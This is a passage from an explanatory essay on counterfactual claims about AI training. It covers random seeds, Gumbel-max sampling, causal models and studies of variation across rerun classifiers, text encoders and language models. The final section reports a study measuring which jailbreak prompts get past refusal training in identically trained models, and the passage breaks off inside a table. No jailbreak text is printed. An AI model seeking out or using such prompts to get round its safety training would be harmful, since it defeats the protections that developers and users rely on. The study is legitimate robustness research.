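But the seed does not fix what the program does with the random numbers. Suppose a program trains on six documents, A to F. To shuffle them, it multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the number of documents left, rounds down, skips that many documents on the list and takes the next one. If the seed produces 0.62, 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 and 0.3, the order is D, A, C, F, B, E. If the developer deletes C, the seed still produces 0.62, but the program multiplies it by five instead of six, so the new order starts with E instead of D.

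| Run | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with C | D, A | C, F | B, E |
| Same seed, shorter list | E, A | D, F | B |
| Original order, gap closed | D, A | F, B | E |
| Original batches, gap left open | D, A | F | B, E |
| C replaced by a new document, G | D, A | G, F | B, E |

The last four rows are all runs without C, and any of them could count as the same run in other respects. Closing the gap preserves the order but changes which documents share a batch. Leaving the gap open preserves the other batches, but F is then the only document in its update and may have more influence. Replacing C keeps the batches the same size, but the model then also trains on G.

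The program could also compute a random number for each document from the seed and the document's text, and sort the documents by those numbers. Deleting C would then leave the others in the same order. Someone would still have to decide how to handle the gap, and whether a shorter run should also shorten the schedule for changing the step size. In reinforcement learning, a model trained without X computes different probabilities, so the same random numbers lead it to different answers. The seed doesn't control hardware rounding either. These details could matter, given how sensitive Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers were to tiny changes.

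Hájek makes a similar point about a universe without chance, where "if I jumped" still covers a huge range of exact starting conditions, a few of which lead to freak results. Lewis also found it unclear what to hold fixed in historical counterfactuals, such as whether to keep the firms that people founded because of an economic depression when asking what would have happened without it. A similar question arises if a developer chose the post-training data after testing a base model trained on X, since a different base model might have led to a different choice. Lewis thought that smaller suppositions, such as the absence of one event within the depression, are easier to judge. A claim about one document is likewise easier to pin down than a claim about a whole web forum, though the table lists several options even for one document.

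Once someone has chosen what to hold fixed, and if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly, the claim is true or false even if nobody carries out the run, just as a claim about a digit of pi is true or false even if nobody has calculated it. If nobody has made the choice, Stalnaker's approach works well. The claim is definitely true if the model passes under every reasonable way of leaving X out, definitely false if it fails under all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. In the two-weight example, it is definitely true that run B's model would have passed with (1, 0) in its data.

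### Reusing the noise when a language model writes

Text generation is a cleaner case because the sampler, the code that draws each token, can store its noise and reuse it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names blue as its favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. If a user changes "blue" to "purple" and the sampler continues with fresh noise, the next sentence might thank the user for asking. If the sampler reuses the original noise, the next sentence says that purple is the color of lavender, which keeps the form of the original.

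Even with stored noise, the result depends on how the sampler works. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with a sampler that lays four outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. The sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and returns the outcome at that point. If it returned outcome 2, what would it have returned for the same u with different probabilities?

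| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New position, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| New position, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | none | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Both orders originally assign outcome 2 to the range between 0.25 and 0.5, so u must be in that range. With the new probabilities, the whole range belongs to outcome 3 in one order and to outcome 4 in the other. The two samplers return each outcome equally often, both before and after the change, so only the code, and no amount of output, can show which order is in use.

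The switch from 2 to 3 is also odd, since the change made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. It allows a switch from one outcome to another only if the change multiplied the second outcome's probability by a larger factor than the first's. With just two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity.

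The Gumbel-max method produces a sampler that meets this condition. For each token, the sampler draws a separate noise value g from the Gumbel distribution, which it can do by computing −ln(−ln v) for a random number v between 0 and 1. It adds g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest ln(probability) + g.

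With this kind of noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with stored noise of 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

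Chatzi and colleagues illustrate stability with the change in the probabilities of A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Any noise that selects A before the change also selects it afterward, because A's total rises and B's falls. In the example with four outcomes, a Gumbel-max sampler that first returned outcome 2 would never switch to 3. It would return 2 again in about 77 percent of cases and switch to 4 in the rest.

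Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token. They note that reusing the seed is not enough, because generation restarts from an input of a different length and the random numbers no longer line up with the same steps. They tested the method on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which can break counterfactual stability. If nobody stored the noise, researchers can draw noise values that would have produced the original text, which gives a range of counterfactual answers instead of one.

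If a chatbot's developer uses a Gumbel-max sampler, these answers describe what that program would have done. Oberst and Sontag instead asked whether patients would have fared differently under other treatment, and they tested their method on simulated cases of sepsis. Nobody can inspect the process behind a real patient's recovery as they could a program's code, so for real patients the Gumbel-max method is an assumption that no one can test with data.

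### Models without hidden noise

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) shows how to reason about counterfactuals without assuming that hidden noise determines every outcome. In Pearl's standard causal models, each variable has exactly one value once all its causes are fixed, including hidden ones. Beckers allows several values. In one example, an untreated patient does not recover. A standard model has to include a hidden fact about whether treatment would have cured her. In a nondeterministic model, it can be true both that she might have recovered with treatment and that she might not have.

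To evaluate a counterfactual, Beckers first adds what actually happened to the causal model, a step he calls actualized refinement. Before this step, an AI model can pass or fail whether or not it is trained with X. The investigator's model was trained with X and failed, so after the step, training with X leads only to failure. Beckers then removes X. The actual run doesn't narrow the outcomes of training without X, so the model might have passed and might have failed. As on Lewis's account, "it would have passed" is false unless every possible run without X passes.

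Beckers assumes only that the facts behind an outcome don't separate neatly into variables that determine it by a stable rule, not that the universe is indeterministic. The seed, for example, is a definite number, but its effect on the run without C depends on how someone handles the gap.

Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, disagrees with Beckers about the role of the actual outcome. Suppose Alice flipped a coin and it landed heads. For Beckers, "If Alice flipped the coin, it would land heads" is true because the coin did land heads. In Barbero's logic this doesn't follow, and he argues that only his version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. The difference matters for a claim such as "If the developer trained with X, the model would fail." Beckers's rule makes this true of the failed model even though 40 percent of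 new runs with X would pass, so the claim should not be read as a forecast.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that when probabilities are added to these models and there are no hidden causes, the probability of necessity (PN) is one minus the chance of failing without X, which is 0.7 here. Lewis's objector reached 97 percent by the same subtraction, but thought there was a hidden fact behind the figure. The paper also proves that if hidden causes are allowed without restriction, the bounds on PN are the same as in deterministic models, 0.5 to 1 in this example.

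Assumptions about how much chance remains once the starting weights are fixed can narrow these bounds. Suppose the probability of failure varies with the starting weights but always stays between 10 and 90 percent, with or without X. Watson and Beckers call this kind of limit a margin condition. If the developer also decides whether to include X without regard to the starting weights, PN must lie between 0.60 and 0.87. The two-weight model would violate the condition because its starting weights fully determine the outcome.

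The answer can also depend on which intermediate steps the causal model includes. Suppose that X always gives the base model a bad habit, and that half of the runs without X produce the habit anyway. Post-training turns the habit into a failure 60 percent of the time, and models without the habit never fail. The failure rates are again 60 percent with X and 30 percent without it. When a run with X fails, there is a 50 percent chance that the habit would have appeared without X. Post-training would then have started from the same condition as in the actual run, so under Beckers's rule the model would still have failed. PN is therefore 0.5, but it is 0.7 if the causal model leaves out the habit.

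Watson and Beckers require models to be causally complete, meaning that they include every cause of the outcome, so the habit has to be included. By that standard, a causal model of training would include the weights after every update. Removing X would change the weights at the first update that used any of it, and if they never returned to their actual values, the rule would preserve nothing from that point on. PN would then be the share of runs that pass when they continue without X from the last checkpoint before X appeared. Lewis's use of chances suggests the same runs.

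## Repeated training of classifiers and text encoders

The examples so far used made-up failure rates. To measure real ones, researchers have to train the same kind of model many times and count how many of the trained models fail. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups did this with image classifiers and with text encoders, which are networks that turn a passage into numbers for another program to use. These models were small enough that a group could train them dozens of times, and in one case hundreds of thousands of times.

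### Equal scores, different failures

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained a set of models that differed only in choices that shouldn't matter, usually the seed, and confirmed that all of them scored about the same on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate behavior that ordinary held-out data doesn't cover. A stress test might use images from a new kind of camera, or change one word in a sentence to see whether the answer changes. Differences in the results could be noise, so they also checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores and whether some models were consistently better than others.

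For images, they trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. Its accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They also fine-tuned one pretrained checkpoint of a larger model, BiT, 30 times. Its accuracy averaged 86.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. One set of stress tests used damaged copies of the ordinary test images. Another set, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

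| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on one kind of damaged image was hard to predict from its accuracy on ordinary images or on other kinds of damage. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its runs still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

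Most of the drop in performance, however, was common to all the runs. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's score by 56 points, and a typical run was within two or three points of that average. An unlucky seed would therefore explain very little of why one of these models did badly on pixelated photographs.

### Weaknesses that belong to one run

D'Amour and colleagues analyzed another case, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random, using a seed, and then fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights. When the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, many sets of output weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the smallest. As the network and the dataset grow, any two draws of the hidden weights lead to models with the same error on ordinary data. Yet changing the seed alone makes the models' predictions differ almost as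 much as that error allows.

Someone who knows the first model's hidden weights can calculate a small shift that roughly triples its error when added to every input. The same shift barely affects the second model, which has a different weak direction. This result concerns a simplified network and a shift chosen to do harm. But it is a reason for caution when a tester finds a failure by searching one model for weak points, because a model from a rerun might not have that weakness.

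A choice that a developer makes by convention can cause the same problem. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and people inherit some variants together so often that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the others.

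### Structural and underspecified failures

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the training data reward the wrong behavior, as happened with the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Every model retrained on the same data should then have the same defect. If underspecification caused the failure, retraining may produce a good model or another bad one.

Suppose an investigator diagnosing a model's failure trains ten more models with the same procedure and data. If all ten fail in the same way, she should look for a cause in the data or the design. If three fail, she can't learn much by deleting a suspected data source and training one more model, since that model would probably have passed even with that source included.

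Reruns also provide more information about a single model when the failure is structural, because the upper and lower bounds on the probability of necessity are equal if every run with X fails.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Removing a misleading pattern tends to lower accuracy on ordinary data, because the pattern helps prediction there. When the failure comes from underspecification, a developer can add a constraint that rules out the bad solutions without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and relies partly on the time of day, which reflects staff routines as well as the patient's condition. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps did as well on held-out data.

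Variation between reruns is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement between them is weaker evidence of a structural failure. Weight decay, for example, made all runs of the two-weight model agree. D'Amour and colleagues mostly changed only seeds, and they expect that varying other conventional choices, such as the batch size or the optimization method, would reveal many more models with equal scores. A failure that appears in ten runs out of ten might therefore disappear if a seemingly minor choice like these were changed.

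A failure can be common to all the models and still vary in severity. On pixelated images, all 50 ResNet-50 models did badly, but some did noticeably worse than others. An investigator would need one explanation for the shared drop in performance and another for the differences between models.

### One model or the whole procedure

BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words. Few groups could afford to train it themselves, so most published findings about BERT came from a small number of released checkpoints, which gave language researchers a practical reason to care about reruns. D'Amour and colleagues trained the large version five times from scratch and fine-tuned each result 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 models all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but the correlation between their choices and the share of women in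 each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, which suggests that pretraining partly determined how closely a model's choices followed the share of women in each occupation.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended this in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining the smaller version of BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's processors, and they released all 25 models. They distinguish the artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, and argue that a result from one artifact supports a claim only about that artifact.

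They then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90 percent of ordinary test examples. One stress test uses pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer." Agreement fell to 82 percent on these pairs, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

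For their main case study, Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun systems on top of each of the 25 encoders. The bias score was again a correlation with the share of women in each of 60 occupations, so a score of zero means no relation. They averaged the five scores for each encoder, and the 25 averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11.

Some of that spread could have come from the pronoun systems, which had their own random seeds. To check, the researchers drew random groups of five systems from the whole collection, regardless of encoder, and averaged each group's scores. The standard deviation of these averages was only 0.05. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the averages for groups that shared an encoder should have varied by about the same amount. They varied more, so most of the variance came from pretraining. Training 25 new pronoun systems on each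 of two encoders gave average scores of 0.37 and 0.57.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

If bias varies this much by chance, it is hard to tell whether a change to the training data reduced it. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both the limited number of training runs and the limited number of test examples. It starts from a table with a column for each pretraining seed and a row for each test example. Each cell records how the model pretrained with that seed did on that example.

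1. Average the whole table to estimate how well the procedure does on average.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are columns, with replacement, so that some seeds come up twice and others not at all.
3. Draw as many test examples as there are rows in the same way.
4. Average the cells for the drawn seeds and examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000), and use the spread of the resulting averages as the uncertainty of the first one.

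If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, the researcher first averages their results. To compare two procedures, she calculates the difference between them in each repetition. The share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign serves as the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result.

The comparison is much more sensitive when the runs are paired by seed. Suppose three encoders have bias scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and further training lowers each by 0.1. If the researcher draws one set of seeds for each repetition and uses it both before and after the further training, the difference is always −0.1. If the researcher draws the two sets separately, the difference can range from −0.5 to 0.3, and this variation obscures the improvement.

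Sellam and colleagues tested both designs on a treatment for gender bias that swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. They first trained each of the 25 encoders for 50,000 steps on the altered text, after the original two million. In the paired comparison, the bias score fell by 0.16 on average (p = 0.001). They compared the treated encoders with the originals rather than with encoders given the same extra training on ordinary text, so some of the fall could in principle come from the extra steps. The score fell for most seeds but not clearly for all, so the result doesn't rule out that the treatment sometimes makes bias worse.

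Then they trained 25 new encoders from scratch on the altered text, so these could not be paired with the original encoders. The average score was 0.06 lower still, but the p-value was 0.13, too high to rule out chance. The p-value dropped to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, so ignoring that the test set is also a sample would have made the improvement look clear.

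Many later studies don't make this kind of comparison. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews recent studies of how reinforcement learning changes a language model's internals, and reports finding none that compared the claimed change with the variation between repeated training runs. In one case it cites, the internal feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

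### Decisions that flip

Average scores can also hide how much predictions for an individual vary between models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple statistical models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were evenly split on another person, whose prediction therefore depended on which model was used.

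They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict reoffending and B₀ predict the opposite, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For 100 models, a unanimous prediction has a self-consistency of 1, an 82 to 18 split about 0.7, and an even split about 0.5. Another experiment used 101 models of a more flexible type. Self-consistency was under 0.7 for about half of the people in the COMPAS test data, and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. But the models' average error rates differed little between racial groups, so a standard fairness check would not have revealed how often the models disagreed about individuals.

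Each of these models was trained on a different random sample of the records. The results therefore show what would happen if the developer had collected slightly different data, which is a broader question than what would happen with another seed. The simple models in the first experiment have essentially one best solution for any given dataset, so a new seed alone would hardly have changed them.

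D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their random seed and performed equally well on ordinary records. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day, both networks changed many of their decisions about who was at risk, but mostly at different points in different patients' records. If a change in hospital routine caused one network to miss a patient, the other might have given a warning.

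Cooper and colleagues propose training many models, combining their predictions by vote, and making no prediction when self-consistency is low. They report that this improves accuracy, and that most standard datasets for studying unfair predictions look close to fair once arbitrariness is accounted for. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes the study, also applies the study's lessons to law and policy.

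Counting flipped decisions can still understate the differences between runs. Two models may both approve a loan, one by a wide margin and the other barely, so a small change in the application could make them disagree. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) proposes comparing the networks' numerical outputs before a threshold turns them into decisions.

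### The case that the variation is harmless

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, which Keller Jordan first released in 2023 as *Calibrated Chaos*, provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Jordan argues that for ordinary training and ordinary test data, differences in accuracy between runs are mostly due to which images happen to be in the test set.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether a developer would benefit from training many models and keeping the best one. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was below average on the second.

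This happens because errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. In one example, 36.2 percent of runs classified a certain image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 percent. A run's high score on one test set is therefore due to luck and doesn't mean it produced a better model. Jordan estimates that with an unlimited test set, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.15.

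Runs reach nearly the same real quality only after enough training. After four passes through the data, they differed in real quality by about 0.5 points, and this difference had almost disappeared after 64 passes. Longer training doesn't make the models identical, though. Summers and Dinneen varied the length of training from 50 to 2,000 passes and found similar variation in performance across that range.

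Jordan also argues that the remaining variation is inevitable. The argument relies on calibration, a property that other researchers had found to hold approximately for neural networks. Calibration means that among the images that 30 percent of runs label "cat", about 30 percent really are cats.

With only two classes, the variance follows in a few steps. Consider the images that a share s of runs label "cat". A share s of them are cats, which runs get wrong with frequency 1 − s, and the others are not cats, which runs get wrong with frequency s. The average error rate on these images is s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s, or 2s(1 − s). For any one image, whether a run gets it right is like a coin flip with variance s(1 − s), which is half the error rate. If the errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n test images is then

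variance ≈ error rate / (2n).

A classifier with a 5 percent error rate on 10,000 test images should have an error variance of 0.0000025 between training runs, or a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan found that the formula predicted the measured variation almost perfectly on 511 two-class tasks. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a minimum for the variance.

Calibration also implies that when all runs agree on an image, they are right. Errors can then occur only where runs disagree, so a procedure that makes any errors must produce models that differ. Exact calibration therefore rules out structural failures, in which every run makes the same mistake. If every rerun of the skin-cancer classifier mistakes ink for cancer, calibration fails on images where ink and cancer no longer go together, and Jordan's proof doesn't apply to them.

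### Which behaviors the argument covers

Jordan's results apply to average accuracy on inputs that resemble the training data. A developer can usually train a classifier once and trust its measured error rate on such inputs. An investigator can likewise be fairly confident that another training run would have produced almost the same overall error rate.

She can't conclude that the rerun would have made the same errors. The result for the image that 36.2 percent of runs got right depends on the seed, even though the overall error rate hardly changes. If the images were loan applicants, this variation could seriously harm an applicant without harming the bank.

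Jordan identifies two further exceptions: unstable fine-tuning, which can produce models of really different quality, and a difference between the training data and the test data. In 1,000 runs of an ImageNet classifier, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation, a group of 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. Jordan found high variation on precisely the test sets that differed most from the training data, and did not know why.

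This agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found three years earlier. If errors were independent across the 50,000 pixelated ImageNet images, the standard deviation in accuracy between the ResNet-50 runs would be at most 0.18 points, but the measured value was 2.4 points. A run that got one pixelated image right was therefore more likely to get others right. On ordinary images, the limit is 0.19 points and the measured value was 0.11, so independent errors could account for all the variation between runs.

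Adding test examples doesn't average out correlated errors. A text encoder that has learned to classify sentence pairs by the words they share will make the same mistake on thousands of examples, while one trained from another seed may avoid most of those errors. Investigators use stress tests to find such shortcuts, and they can't assume that a rerun would have learned the same shortcut just because its ordinary test score would have been the same.

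## Repeated pretraining of generative language models

Pretraining a generative language model, the kind of network chatbots are built from, usually costs far more than training a classifier or a text encoder, so few groups have done it repeatedly. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about what repeated runs would show. They use the term path dependence for the degree to which a model's final behavior depends on small details of its training, such as the initial weights or the order of the data.

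Those who expect high path dependence think a network can settle into any of several ways of handling the same text, and that once it has learned one, the gradients that would teach it another become small. Chance differences early in training could then have lasting effects. Those who expect low path dependence think training keeps replacing early solutions with more efficient ones until nearly every run behaves the same way. They point out that induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, form at about the same point in training in models of many sizes. A middle view is that path dependence varies between training procedures, and that reinforcement learning is more path dependent than pretraining because the model trains on its own answers.

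If path dependence is low, the investigator's claim that her model would have passed without X is, in practice, clearly true or false, because any rerun without X would give the same result, whatever she held fixed. If path dependence is high, few such claims are clearly true or false, because the result depends on the seed and on what replaces X. Evidence for high path dependence is easier to get than evidence for low path dependence. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show some path dependence, while two runs that agree on every test might still differ on an untested input.

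### Average scores

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each, making ten runs per size with the originals. All the runs used the same 300 billion tokens of English text, and the seed set both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled into batches. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at similar points in training.

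In two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, the loss jumped suddenly during training, and final accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Statistics computed from the weights of these two runs started to look abnormal long before accuracy dropped. However, the statistics reliably predicted final accuracy only after 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, when stopping a bad run would save little computation. A developer who saw such jumps would probably not release the model, so released models may vary less than training runs in general.

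In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten much larger models, each with 7 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens per model. The data came in the same order every time, and only the initial weights differed. The table shows some of their results for the finished models. The last column gives the largest standard deviation expected if the runs made their errors independently on each question. For an average accuracy a on n questions, this is the square root of a(1 − a)/n.

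| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Most expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| MMLU (exam questions), answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
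| MMLU, answer in words | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

On most of these tests, scores varied between runs no more than independent errors would produce, and the tests with the fewest questions had the largest standard deviations. Jordan found the same pattern in image classifiers.

The exception is MMLU when the models answered with a letter from A to D. Their scores were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but varied more between runs than independent errors would explain. Perhaps each run favored certain letters, which would make its errors on different questions correlated. When the models chose between the answers written out in words, they scored higher and the excess variation disappeared.

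Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, is more pessimistic. He pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model eight times with different random seeds, each time on 100 billion tokens, and reports that benchmark accuracy varied by 2 to 4 percent, enough to hide the differences between network designs that he wanted to study. Accuracy still varied substantially when he fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable.

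The two sets of results are closer than they appear. If a "swing" is the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, it should be nearly three times the standard deviation. Swings of 2 to 4 points then correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points, similar to what Madaan and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge and HumanEval. Variation of this size can mislead a researcher looking for a 2-point improvement, but it would rarely explain why a model did 20 points worse than expected.

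### Individual answers and words

Runs with similar scores can still answer different questions correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 between fully trained models of the same size. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 percent. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers. Models this small often give several answers similar probabilities, so a slight difference between runs can change which one they choose. Larger models might therefore agree more.

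The runs also varied widely on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which are small or poorly constructed, rather than to real differences in bias. But the results from Sellam and colleagues' 25 encoders are a reason not to dismiss such differences in general.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the Pythia runs gave to each possible next token. This can reveal differences that do not change the model's top choice. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and p′(s), then

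divergence = sum over all tokens of p(s) × log(p(s)/p′(s)).

The divergence is 0 if each token has the same probability under both models. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53.

The researchers averaged this over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. The differences between runs went through four phases.

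| Updates | Difference between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | every token about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | common words, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | words that depend on the context |
| After 2,000 | falls slowly, and faster in larger models | words that depend on more distant context |

The models kept getting better at predicting text, even in the third phase, when they were becoming less alike. In the fourth phase, the larger models became more alike again, but the smallest never did and ended about as different from one another as they had started. This supports the view that path dependence is low for larger models, though the largest here had only 410 million weights. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten runs at each size. At 410 million weights, these included one of the two runs that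 went wrong, which may have made models of that size look less alike than they usually are.

The averages don't show how agreement varied by type of word. Runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before it. Harmful answers often depend on words on which the runs agreed less, such as the name of a drug.

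### A study of refusals

The models described so far only predict text. Many reported failures involve chatbots that answer requests they should have refused, a behavior that developers try to prevent in post-training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether such failures recur when developers repeat pretraining. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training.)

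Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 25 data recipes, it includes three models with one billion weights, pretrained from different seeds on 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues put all 75 base models through the same post-training twice, producing 150 models. Each run began with supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, followed by preference tuning. The two post-training seeds differed only in the order of the training examples.

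The researchers gave every model the same 3,212 prompts, all of which it should have refused, and sampled 20 answers to each. A separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a non-refusal rate on each prompt, and the researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models. The correlation is high when two models tend to fail on the same prompts, even if one of them fails more often overall.

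### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model fails to refuse a prompt half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. This noise lowers the measured correlation between any two models, so even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this noise in three steps.

1. Divide each model's 20 answers to every prompt into two sets of ten, and correlate the rates from one set with the rates from the other. Call this correlation h.
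2. Estimate the reliability of the rates from all 20 answers as ρ = 2h/(1 + h).
3. Divide the measured correlation between models A and B by the square root of ρ for A times ρ for B.

For one data recipe, the measured correlation was 0.930 between two models from the same base model and 0.767 between models from different pretraining runs. Dividing by the reliabilities, which were around 0.945, gives corrected correlations of 0.984 and 0.81. The gap was already present before the correction.

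The researchers also repeated the post-training of twelve models from the same base models and seeds, changing only how they split the work among processors. The corrected correlation between the first and second versions was 0.9999. This suggests that the correction leaves no noise that could be mistaken for a difference between models.

A user who asked two of these models the same question once would hardly notice the difference between pretraining runs. A more general version of the formula in step 2 implies that single answers from the same model would correlate at about 0.46 across prompts, compared with about 0.37 for single answers from two runs of the same recipe. Most of the disagreement between single answers therefore comes from sampling, and a tester would have to ask each question many times to see the difference between runs clearly.

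### Which prompts a model fails on

The table gives the average corrected correlations across all 25 recipes and how often reliable failures recurred. A reliable failure is a prompt that a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Reliable failures that recur in the other model |
|---|---|---|
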